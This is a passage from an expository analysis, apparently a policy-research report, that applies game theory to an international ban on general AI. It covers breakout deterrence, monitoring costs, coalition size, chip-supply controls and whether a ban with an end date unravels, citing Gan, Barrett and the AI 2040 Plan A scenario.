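| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

T, C and R never change in this example, and a 32% chance of timely detection is always enough to deter a breakout. But inspectors have less and less time to make a finding, so they have to search harder and monitoring costs more. At month 18.9 the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, and monitoring uses up the whole 1.5 that each country gains from the ban. By month 24 the two countries could still deter each other, but each would get only 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

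The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same during those two years, so someone comparing them would see no change. Gan contrasts this with the shifts in power that Powell describes and concludes that the visible gap is a poor guide to how long a state has to respond.

### How far the date moves

The date of failure depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the ban can hold |
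|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The follower relies entirely on its own research | never begins |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
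| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | never begins |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the planned restart, so the ban does not fail at that point.

A follower that relies on its own research is more dangerous because its progress does not fade as it catches up and speeds up as computing power grows. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. A ban could then begin only if monitoring were cheaper. At half the monitoring cost, the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months.

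When rivals are equal, any secret progress immediately puts the violator ahead. Monitoring can deter this only if a breakout needs a lead of some length to be decisive. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause was easiest to keep when the two states were level, but the model leaves out the time each side needs to respond, which equal rivals lack here.

An indefinite ban would have to outlast all these dates. As computing power grows, the catch-up time in Gan's model eventually halves about once a year, so the cost of each unit of monitoring would have to halve every year. Even free monitoring would not be enough if a state needed time to restart. For equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula implies that the window for responding shrinks to one month after about 49 months. From then on, a state that needed a month to restart would be too late even if it discovered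 the breakout on the first day.

This makes the growth of computing power an obvious target for a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need relatively few players to cooperate. The draft by Scher and colleagues tracks new chips but allows their production. They estimate that if states instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve safe uses of existing AI.

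Better algorithms could also speed up the clock. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training. If that continued while computing power grew fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, a secret programme's effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is close to the faster case in the table. Sudden advances could be worse, because they give little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in computation. A new discovery that helped a secret programme as much as having 7.2 times more chips would move Gan's clock forward by about 17 months at once.

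### What Gan assumes

These dates rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 81% share for diffusion is the value that makes the model fit those two figures, and nobody has measured it. Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence.

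Gan also assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that time shrank as computing power grew, the last workable month would fall from 18.9 to 12.4. Gan solves the game separately at each review date, so the countries ignore what will happen at the next one.

The least certain assumption may be that a state loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout by the follower is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps for sabotage or coercion.

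The finding that the response window shrinks is better supported than the date of the last workable month. In every case that starts with a response window, the window is shorter by month 24. Doubling the length of the takeoff period moves the last workable month only from 18.9 to 19.1. But the shrinking also depends on computing power continuing to grow during the ban.

### Evidence of danger and progress on safety

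New evidence that general AI is dangerous could counteract a rise in temptation over time. In the running example, each additional 0.1 of shared harm from developing it lowers the temptation ratio by about 0.045. Such evidence might also make governments willing to pay more for monitoring, because they would have more to lose in a race.

The threat to race can lose credibility if racing is too dangerous. In the earlier scenario with an 80% risk of catastrophe, Gan finds that the ban is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28% risk in a race, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain much less from a ban. The ban then lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

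Safety research has a similarly uneven effect. In the last row of the sensitivity table, the treaty requires the follower to match the leader's safety research. This lowers the risk under the ban from 10% to 6.8% and raises C to 2.6. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months, and the ban lasts until month 25.5.

Gan assumes that this extra safety disappears if anyone breaks the ban, but a violator could probably still use much of the knowledge. If safety research halved the risk of catastrophe in every outcome, T would be 3.7, C 2.65 and R 1.6. The temptation ratio would rise from 0.318 to 0.5, and the shortest workable window would be 17.8 months, so a ban with a 12-month window could not begin. This would matter because general AI would still be dangerous in this example, with a 10% chance of catastrophe in a lone breakout and a 20% chance in a race.

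### Technologies that make compliance easier

States could also reduce the temptation by investing in something that replaces the banned technology. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, worked out which investments a climate treaty should require. In each round of their model, countries invest in technology and then choose high or low emissions. If anyone breaks the agreement, all of them return to business as usual. The result depends on the type of technology:

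- Clean technology, such as renewable energy, reduces the benefit of polluting.
- Brown technology, such as drilling equipment, increases that benefit.
- Adaptation technology, such as sturdier infrastructure, reduces the harm that pollution does to the country itself.

Sufficiently patient countries can invest the efficient amount in each of the three kinds of technology. If they are less patient, the best self-enforcing treaty requires them to invest more than the efficient amount in clean technology and less in the other two. The extra clean investment is wasteful in itself, but a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less by cheating.

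Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could be the clean technology of a ban. Governments would have less reason to break the ban if narrow AI provided many of the medical and economic benefits they want from general AI, for example by reading medical scans. But narrow AI that writes software or designs chips might be closer to brown technology, because it could speed up a secret programme to build general AI. The chips, data centres and experienced engineers used for narrow AI can also be used for such a programme.

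Suppose narrow AI adds the same amount to a state's payoff whenever the state holds back, and nothing when the state develops general AI, since general AI would provide the same benefits anyway. C and S then rise while T and R stay the same. The table applies this to the running example, using Gan's cost of monitoring.

| Benefit of narrow AI | C | S | Temptation ratio | Shortest workable window |
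|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.318 | 6.9 months |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.273 | 5.4 months |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.182 | 3.0 months |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.091 | none: the rival would not respond |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 | below zero | no deterrence needed |

If narrow AI gives governments a benefit of 0.3, it would help the ban even if the chips behind it cut the response window from 12 months to four, but if the benefit is only 0.1, the same chips would make the ban impossible. Whether narrow AI helps the ban therefore depends on how much it is worth to governments and how much it speeds up a breakout, and nobody has measured either.

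A benefit of 0.5 is in one way worse for the ban than 0.3, because State B would no longer respond to a breakout. State A would still gain 0.2 from an unanswered breakout, but State B would get 1.1 by waiting and only 1.0 by racing. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes the same problem in climate treaties. A country with a lot of green technology has little interest in polluting, even to punish another country, so a treaty may have to limit its green investment. A ban could avoid this problem with a punishment other than racing, such as sanctions, or with narrow AI so useful that C exceeded T.

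Harstad and colleagues also find that the countries with the least to gain from cooperation should invest the most in clean technology and the least in brown technology, because they are the most tempted to cheat. Under a ban, the most reluctant state would have to rely most on narrow AI and keep the fewest general-purpose chips. Those terms would make it easier to trust as a member, but it might refuse to join because of them.

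## How many states can a self-enforcing ban hold, and what if more become able to build general AI?

No state has to sign a treaty, so a reluctant one can stay out. In a two-player game, that would prevent a ban, because one state cannot make one alone. With many players, some can stay out while the others refrain from building general AI. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mainly for treaties on pollution. They call an agreement internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

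### Why few states sign

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) gives a simple model with N identical states. In the version used here, a state that holds back loses k and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of b. If z states hold back, each of them gets bz − k and each of the others gets bz. A state loses more than it gains from its own restraint (k > b), but all N would be better off if all held back (k < Nb).

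Each state first decides whether to sign. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Outsiders never hold back, because they would pay k to gain b. In a group of s members, one member's restraint is worth sb to the group and costs k, so the members hold back only if s is at least k/b. The stable coalition is the smallest whole number at or above k/b, for three reasons:

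- If a member leaves a coalition of exactly this size, the others are too few for restraint to be worthwhile. They stop too, and the state that left loses its share of the gains.
- If a member leaves a larger coalition, the others carry on. The state that left saves k and loses only b, so it does better outside.
- An outsider that joined would pay k and gain b, so it stays out.

If k is 5 and b is 2, then k/b is 2.5 and three states sign. Each member gets 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, while each outsider gets 6 without holding back. With 100 states in all, the total gain is 585. If all 100 held back, each would get 195 and the total would be 19,500, so the stable treaty yields only 3% of the possible gain.

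The next table keeps b at 2 and raises the cost of restraint.

| Cost of restraint (k) | Members of the stable coalition | Total gain it achieves | Total gain if all 100 states held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 585 | 19,500 |
| 49 | 25 | 3,775 | 15,100 |
| 99 | 50 | 5,050 | 10,100 |
| 149 | 75 | 3,825 | 5,100 |
| 199 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All 100 states join only when the treaty brings them almost no benefit. A coalition holds together if losing one member would make restraint pointless for the rest, and in a large coalition that is true only when the benefits of restraint barely exceed what members give up. Barrett concludes that a treaty can secure full cooperation among the world's 200 or so countries only when the total gains are small. Medium-sized coalitions can still achieve a lot, as the table shows.

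The gains from cooperating can be small even when the danger is large. Barrett gives the example of the ozone layer, where the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Fear of general AI could likewise lead each country to want a ban regardless of what others do, as in the world that Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony, and a treaty would then add little.

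Real treaties fit the pattern fairly well. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004), a survey of the field, reports that the climate convention of 1992, which set no specific cuts, had 186 parties. Only 38 industrialised countries had originally accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol that followed. The few studies of treaties' effects suggested that the signatories of several pollution treaties did little more than they would have done anyway. Many signatures on a declaration about AI would likewise be weak evidence that the same states would accept a ban.

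### When the punishers would rather forgive

The folk theorem seems to allow a much larger ban, since grim trigger can sustain full restraint among any number of patient states. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. After a violation, all N states would do better to agree to start again than to carry out the punishment, so the threat would not deter a state that expects them to do so.

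A renegotiation-proof agreement avoids this, because the states that have to punish would not want to call the punishment off. Barrett uses a strategy named Getting-Even, in which a state holds back unless it has broken the agreement less often than another state has. After one violation, the violator therefore holds back alone for a round while all the others do as they like, and then everyone returns to the agreement. In the punishment round, each punisher gets b from the violator's restraint. If the punishers forgave the violation at once, each would get Nb − k. They prefer to punish only if b is at least Nb − k, or

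N ≤ 1 + k/b.

With k at 5 and b at 2, the limit is three states, the same as in the membership game. With three states, a punisher gets 2 by punishing and 1 by forgiving. With four, it still gets 2 by punishing but gets 3 by forgiving, so it forgives. With 100, it gets 195 by forgiving. A punisher loses more as the group grows, because it gives up the restraint of all the others. Barrett also proves that the limit would be no higher if only some members punished. The limit holds even when states barely discount the future. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had earlier used both kinds of model and found that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

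Two states always pass this test. In the running example, suppose State A breaks the ban and then has to hold back for a round while State B develops general AI. B gets 3.2 in that round but would get only 2.5 by forgiving A, so it would not want to cancel the punishment. In a race of fixed length, by contrast, both states would gain by ending the race early. But this punishment makes little sense for general AI, because B's reward for carrying it out would be the technology the ban is meant to prevent. B would need some other reward, such as chips that A had to hand over.

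Barrett also argues that a treaty able to stop members from leaving needs nothing more to make them comply, because the worst a cheating member can do is what it would do after leaving. This assumes that every state can see what the others do. A state that secretly broke a ban would gain a head start that it wouldn't get by leaving, since leaving would alert the others. A ban would therefore need monitoring even if no member wanted to leave.

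### Coalitions that shrink as the danger grows

Most of this work treats countries as identical and considers only the final coalition. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models countries that differ from one another and join or leave one at a time. In its numerical example, pollution harms three countries but not a fourth. If countries can leave freely, the coalition always ends up with two of the three vulnerable countries. Total emissions then fall from 15.7 to 14.4, compared with 11.3 if all four cooperated.

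The full coalition becomes stable if leaving carries a penalty of at least 1.424, the amount the unharmed country would otherwise gain by quitting. Even then, all four countries join only if the unharmed one starts the process, which has a 19% chance in the example. If a vulnerable country starts, the coalition stops at two, because the penalty keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to join. Grabisch and colleagues then divide the gains according to what each country added on joining. The unharmed country gets 4.5, the same as it would get alone.

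The draft by Scher and colleagues penalizes withdrawal in this way, since a state that withdraws must give up its large clusters and may still face attack. This could keep the founding members from leaving. But the countries in the 2026 model ignore the penalty when deciding whether to join, whereas real governments would take it into account.

An approaching catastrophe can cause states to leave a coalition. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) simulates 12 world regions facing a climate tipping event that becomes possible at 2°C of warming. The stable coalition shrinks as temperatures rise. India leaves around 2046, when the world reaches 2°C, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event, while the rich regions stay. The approaching danger gives each region more reason to cut emissions, but it also makes relying on other regions' cuts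 more attractive, and in the simulation the second effect is stronger. The coalition stays larger if its members share the gains by Shapley value, a rule that gives each member the average of what it adds to the group.

For the most part, one state's restraint could not make up for another's. If it could, growing alarm about general AI could split a coalition in the same way.

### One breakout may undo everyone's restraint

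Emission cuts add up, so a single defector does limited damage. If one of the 100 states in Barrett's model stops cutting emissions, each of the others gets a payoff of 193 instead of 195. But in the running example, a breakout reduces the other state's payoff from 2.5 to 0.6.

A ban is closer to what economists call a weakest-link public good, where every country gets only as much protection as the least careful one provides. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) applies this model to disease control, since an outbreak in one country can reach all the others. No country can free-ride, because relaxing its efforts lowers its own protection too. Each country does best to match the lowest level of effort among the others, up to the level it would choose for itself. Identical countries therefore only have to coordinate on a common level.

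This makes every state that could build general AI pivotal. Suppose there are 20 such states, each with the payoffs of the running example, and one openly leaves the ban. The others would race, because racing gets them 1.0 and waiting gets them 0.6, and the state that left would get 1.0 instead of 2.5. The threat to race is as credible with 20 states as with two. In Barrett's model, the threat to punish weakened as the group grew, because the punishers stood to lose the restraint of more states. Here, the departure has already destroyed most of the benefit that the others could protect by waiting.

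The comparison is inexact because a country that neglects disease control saves only the cost of its efforts, while a state that secretly breaks out of the ban may win lasting control over the others. If T is above C, the ban still needs timely detection. The other states would also rather persuade a departing state to return than race against it, and that state could demand concessions for coming back.

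Caparrós and Finus show that when countries in a weakest-link treaty differ, the one that wants the least protection can veto anything higher. No coalition that raises the level of protection is stable unless the others pay that country to take part. With payments, even a coalition of all countries can be stable if one of them cares far more than the rest, but the gains tend to be small in such cases.

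The state least willing to join a ban might be the one least worried about general AI. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. The least willing state might also be the one most likely to win a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the inequality that Aarne and Petrie use to the decision to join. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, a state with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. A state that was behind could lower that threshold by offering it concessions.

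Every additional capable state makes all of this harder. The table gives three illustrations, which treat the states as independent of each other:

- The second column assumes that each state has a 90% chance of being worried enough to keep a ban.
- The third extends the coordination game with an extra shared harm of 1.0, in which a state needed to be 57% sure of its one rival. It assumes that several breakouts would be as bad for the others as one.
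- The fourth assumes that each state has a 1% chance of attempting a breakout in any year.

| States able to build general AI | Chance that all are worried enough | Confidence needed in each of the others | Chance of at least one attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 57% | 18% |
| 5 | 59% | 87% | 39% |
| 10 | 35% | 94% | 63% |
| 20 | 12% | 97% | 87% |

Governments would not act independently, since they would see much of the same evidence. An accident that frightened one would probably frighten others, which would raise the figures in the second column.

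Some public goods require only a minimum number of contributors. Suppose a treaty works if at least M states join, and its benefit to each state outweighs the burden of joining. With exactly M members, the treaty would fail if any of them left, so each wants to stay. With one more member, the treaty would survive any single departure, so each would rather leave and avoid the burden. The treaty therefore ends up with M members or none.

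Negotiators can create such a threshold by having a treaty take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified it. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than these clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help states to coordinate. For a ban, though, it would matter which M states ratified. If the United States and China could both build general AI, the ban would need both of them, however many other states joined.

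### How fast training gets cheaper

The states that matter are therefore those able to build general AI. There are few today, but there will be more if the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the computation needed to reach a given ability is falling. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then used three families of Llama models, each containing models of different sizes trained in the same way, to estimate how much extra computation increases ability. They attributed any improvement that computation could not explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed falls about sixfold each year, but the three families give very different results, so the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall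 each year. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about ninefold.

Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several estimates. In one of them, methods improved by a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that depend on scale. The table shows how long a hundredfold improvement would take at different rates.

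| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Years for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | about 50 |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 4.7 |
| Cost of running a model, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2 times | 3.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 times | 2.1 |

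A hundredfold improvement would move a model from the draft treaty's ceiling down to the level below which nobody needs permission. This would take about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, instead of about four at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

The estimate in the first row matters most for poor or small states. If most new methods help only in very large training runs, a state with few chips gains little from them, and the number of capable states may grow slowly. Ho and colleagues assume that the rate is the same at every scale and say they lack the data to test this.

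Chips also improve. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, so inspectors would have to watch a growing share of the world's hardware. A state outside the treaty could also buy more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better methods, better hardware and rising investment into a growth rate of about tenfold a year. At that rate, a state with a hundredth of the necessary resources would catch up in two years.

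### What a newcomer stands to gain

A founding member of the ban negotiated terms that suit it. In Gan's model, the two founders share strategic control equally, but a newcomer might have much less control. The table uses Gan's formulas to recalculate the payoffs for states with smaller shares, assuming each state's share is the same under the ban and in a race. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to any of them.

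| Share of control | Under the ban (C) | In a race (R) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a founder) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 25% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 57% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.04 | 68% |
| 0% | 0.7 | −0.2 | 74% |

A newcomer with a quarter of the control has slightly less to lose than a founder (1.2 instead of 1.5) but far more to gain (1.6 instead of 0.7), because the ban preserves an order in which the newcomer has little influence. With the same 12-month response window, deterring it would take 2.2 times as many findings a month as deterring a founder. At Gan's prices, this would cost 1.9, more than the 1.2 that the ban is worth to the newcomer, so it would refuse to join if it had to pay the same as the founders.

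The founders could cover it from their own gains. Each gains 1.5 from the ban and uses 0.86 of that to watch the other, leaving 0.64. That would be enough to deter one such newcomer if a breakout took it at least 36 months, or two if it took each of them 72. States that start far behind might well need that long at first, but cheaper training would shorten the time.

The prospect of newcomers also lowers the founders' effective discount factors. In the running example, a founder with a 5% discount rate and a five-year wait for punishment keeps to the ban only if it thinks the yearly chance of an outsider ending the ban is below about 16%.

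### Could a coalition that controls chips manage without the rest?

Scher and colleagues believe that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains how this could work even if some countries didn't join. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If China, the United States and their close allies joined, outsiders could hardly make competitive chips, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete.

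The coalition would also forbid its citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere. It would use espionage, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage against outsiders. Members would get access to supervised computing for permitted uses.

In a weakest-link game, the ban needs every capable state to hold back. Under this plan, the coalition would need only the members that control the supply of chips, provided it can keep other states from becoming capable. Enforcement could also be easier to arrange than restraint, because a single willing power can block exports or sabotage a data centre. If the United States or China would be better off doing this, it would act even if no other member helped.

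But each state with a monopoly in the supply chain would be pivotal and could demand large concessions for joining or staying. China would also be pivotal, because if it stayed out, the coalition would face a large rival with its own chips. China is trying to reproduce every step of the chain on its own, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes its progress as slow.

The plan also depends on chips remaining scarce and necessary. Chip controls would remove two of outsiders' three sources of growth, better hardware and larger purchases, but would leave the third, better methods. The team accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. If the coalition held outsiders to a hundredth of the computation they needed, better methods would close the gap in about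 two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or in about 50 years if outsiders benefited only from improvements that work at any scale. The ban on research would slow progress further, since most of the leading developers would be inside the coalition, though a few of their researchers could undo some of that slowdown by moving abroad.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for putting pressure on outsiders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four nuclear states outside it, including North Korea, but the team says a single reckless project could cancel the restraint of every member of a ban. A coalition would therefore have to be more successful against outsiders than the nuclear powers have been. Striking an outsider would also carry a higher risk of war than striking a member, because the outsider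 never agreed to treat a strike as legitimate.

These objections are weaker against a temporary ban. Chip controls could plausibly hold back most outsiders for some years, and the team itself warns that a coalition formed later would have a harder task. Members that expected the controls to stop working by a certain date would have reason to plan for the end of the ban before then.

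## Does a ban with an end date unravel before it ends?

As the last day of a ban approaches, a state has less to lose by breaking it. On the last day it has nothing to lose, because the ban will be over before the other states can respond by abandoning it too. Game theorists have long used this point to argue that cooperation with a known end date should fail from the start.

### Working back from the last round

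Suppose State A and State B agree to a five-round ban, with the payoffs of the running example in each round. In round five, neither state can punish the other in a later round, so both develop general AI, as they did in the single unwatched round.

In round four, both sides know that round five will be a race. Neither side can make round five worse by cheating now or better by holding back, so both break the ban in round four as well. The same reasoning applies to rounds three, two and one.

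This method of solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. Each state gets 5.0 over the five rounds instead of 12.5. Greater patience does not help, because the argument holds even if the discount factor is 1. A longer ban does not help either, provided both states know which round is the last and each expects the other to follow the argument.

But governments go on dealing with each other after a treaty expires, so the ban unravels only if a state can expect the same future after the end date whether or not it cheated.

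### An end that nobody can date

Now suppose that the ban has no fixed term but a 10% chance of ending each year. It lasts ten years on average, the same as a treaty with a ten-year term. But even in the tenth year, the ban has a 90% chance of continuing for another, so states have no known final year from which to reason backwards.

With a discount rate of 5% and a response within a year, the 10% yearly chance that the ban ends lowers the discount factor from 0.952 to 0.857, still well above the threshold of 0.318. The ban can therefore enforce itself until it ends. The same would be true for any yearly chance up to about 67%.

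But that chance has to stay roughly steady. If both states can foresee it passing 67% in some future year and staying there, they should expect the ban to fail in that year, which then acts as a last round.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, so it initially has no last round. But any party can create one by giving twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Having to give up large clusters during that year would make it harder for a departing state to prepare a breakout.

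### A ban that ends when AI is safe

Many supporters of a ban want it to end when a condition is met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

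The statement does not specify who decides when its conditions have been met. Scientists could disagree for years about whether they had reached a consensus. The statement also does not specify which countries' publics have to agree. The Institute's poll, in which 64% wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety, covered only Americans.

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Their treaty's Executive Council could amend it only by consensus, so the United States and China would each have a veto.

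A veto stops an impatient state from ending the ban alone, but it also lets a state that is behind prolong the ban after the scientific problem is solved. The leading state would have a motive to declare the problem solved too early. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The ban could then end before the conditions for lifting it are met.

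Progress towards the condition would increase the temptation to cheat. If researchers removed the risk of catastrophe altogether, Gan's formulas would give T = 4.2, C = 2.8 and R = 2.2, and the temptation ratio would rise from 0.318 to 0.70. At Gan's monitoring costs, a ban would then need a response window of at least 54 months, compared with 6.9 in the original example. The race would do less harm if general AI really were safe by then, but it would be worse if a government believed the problem was solved when it was only half solved.

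Even honest states would prepare for the restart by buying chips, training engineers and planning their first large training runs. All this could be legal, but it would make a breakout faster, and each state would see the other preparing.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its Plan A scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Plan A therefore permits general AI and delays only more capable AI.

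The year 2040 is closer to a forecast than a fixed end date. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's writers, report that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. They also report that the writers give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

The plan's supporters want the pause to end partly because they expect it to fail otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two:

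- Arms control agreements tend to break down.
- Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which could give a secret project a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.
- Cheaper training would eventually put dangerous AI within reach of ordinary research equipment.
- A long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help with, such as engineered pandemics.

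The alternative is "Plan S", a much longer halt. According to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal is stable and that more capable AI would add little to safety research or would be too risky. They should prefer Plan A if they think the deal is unstable and that more capable AI would be safe and helpful. In that case, restarting early under supervision would be better than restarting later in the middle of a race.

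Plan A is also meant to make a breakdown less rewarding. Kokotajlo wants both countries to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it fails, so that a new race would be no faster than the one they had avoided. But a government that expected a race would have a strong reason to keep its data centres. The promise would be more credible if the rival government could carry it out. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

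### Giving states something to lose at the end

The five-round ban unravelled because its last round had only one equilibrium, a race. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) showed that cooperation can survive in a long enough game with a known end if the game played in each round has both a better and a worse equilibrium for each player. The players agree to finish with the better one if everyone has cooperated and with the worse one if anyone has cheated.

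For a ban, the better equilibrium could be a managed restart, in which both states develop general AI slowly and under inspection. Suppose a managed restart is worth 2.0 to each state and a race is worth 1.0. A state that cheats in the last round of the ban gains 0.7 but triggers a race, which loses it 1.0 a round later. With the discount factor of 0.784 used earlier, that loss is worth 0.78 today, which is more than the gain, so the state complies. Cheating is easier to deter in earlier rounds, because a violator would also lose what remained of the ban.

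The managed restart must itself be an equilibrium. If either state could gain by sprinting while the other proceeded carefully, both would expect a race regardless of what had happened before, and the ban would unravel again. The threat to race after a violation also has the weakness Barrett found in other punishments, because both states would still prefer the managed restart at that point.

If a breakout could win lasting control, the other state might have no chance to punish it at the restart. Inspectors would have to find the breakout in time, as in the breakout model. The next table shows how likely timely detection must be, depending on what a state expects when the ban ends. The table leaves out whatever the state gets while it waits.

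| Value of the restart to each state | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (a race) | 100% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2.0 | 55% |
| 2.5 (as good as a lasting ban) | 32% |
| 3.2 (as good as a successful breakout) | 0% |

A state that expects a race whether or not it breaks the ban loses nothing by being caught, so only the certainty of being caught can deter it. If it instead expects a restart worth as much to it as a successful breakout, it does not need deterring.

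### Doubt about the other side

Backward induction also requires each state to be sure that the other will cheat whenever it would benefit from cheating. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that even slight doubt about this can greatly change the outcome.

Suppose A thinks B might be a government that will keep the ban until A breaks it, even in the last round. Otherwise, B will race from the start. A considers either racing at once or keeping the ban until the last round unless B breaks it first. Without discounting, over five rounds, A's payoffs are as follows:

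| | B keeps the ban until A breaks it | B races from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A races at once | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| A waits until the last round | 13.2 | 4.6 |

A should wait if it sees more than about a 6% chance that B is the honest kind. Over 20 rounds, a 1.4% chance is enough. A calculating B then has reason to imitate an honest government, because A will cooperate for as long as the pretence lasts. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues proved that, with this kind of doubt, the number of rounds in which anyone cheats stays within a fixed limit, however long the game is. In a long game, the players therefore cooperate in most rounds, and the cheating comes near the end.

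This helps a ban only if a state can survive being wrong about its rival. In the example, A loses 0.4 if B races from the start. If B's first violation could give it permanent control, A would need to be much surer that B would comply.

### Known endings in practice

People in experiments do cooperate in games with a known last round, although backward induction predicts no cooperation at all. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reviews earlier experiments and reports a new one, in which people played games of four or eight rounds many times with changing partners. At first, they cooperated more when cooperation was more valuable. With experience, they tended to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and that round came earlier the more they played.

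Governments would probably negotiate a ban on general AI only once or twice, so they would have little chance to learn from experience to cheat earlier. They could still work out the reasons for cheating earlier in advance, and they would have far more at stake than players in a laboratory experiment.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had an end date. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it for five more, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites this history as a reason not to let an AI deal run too long.

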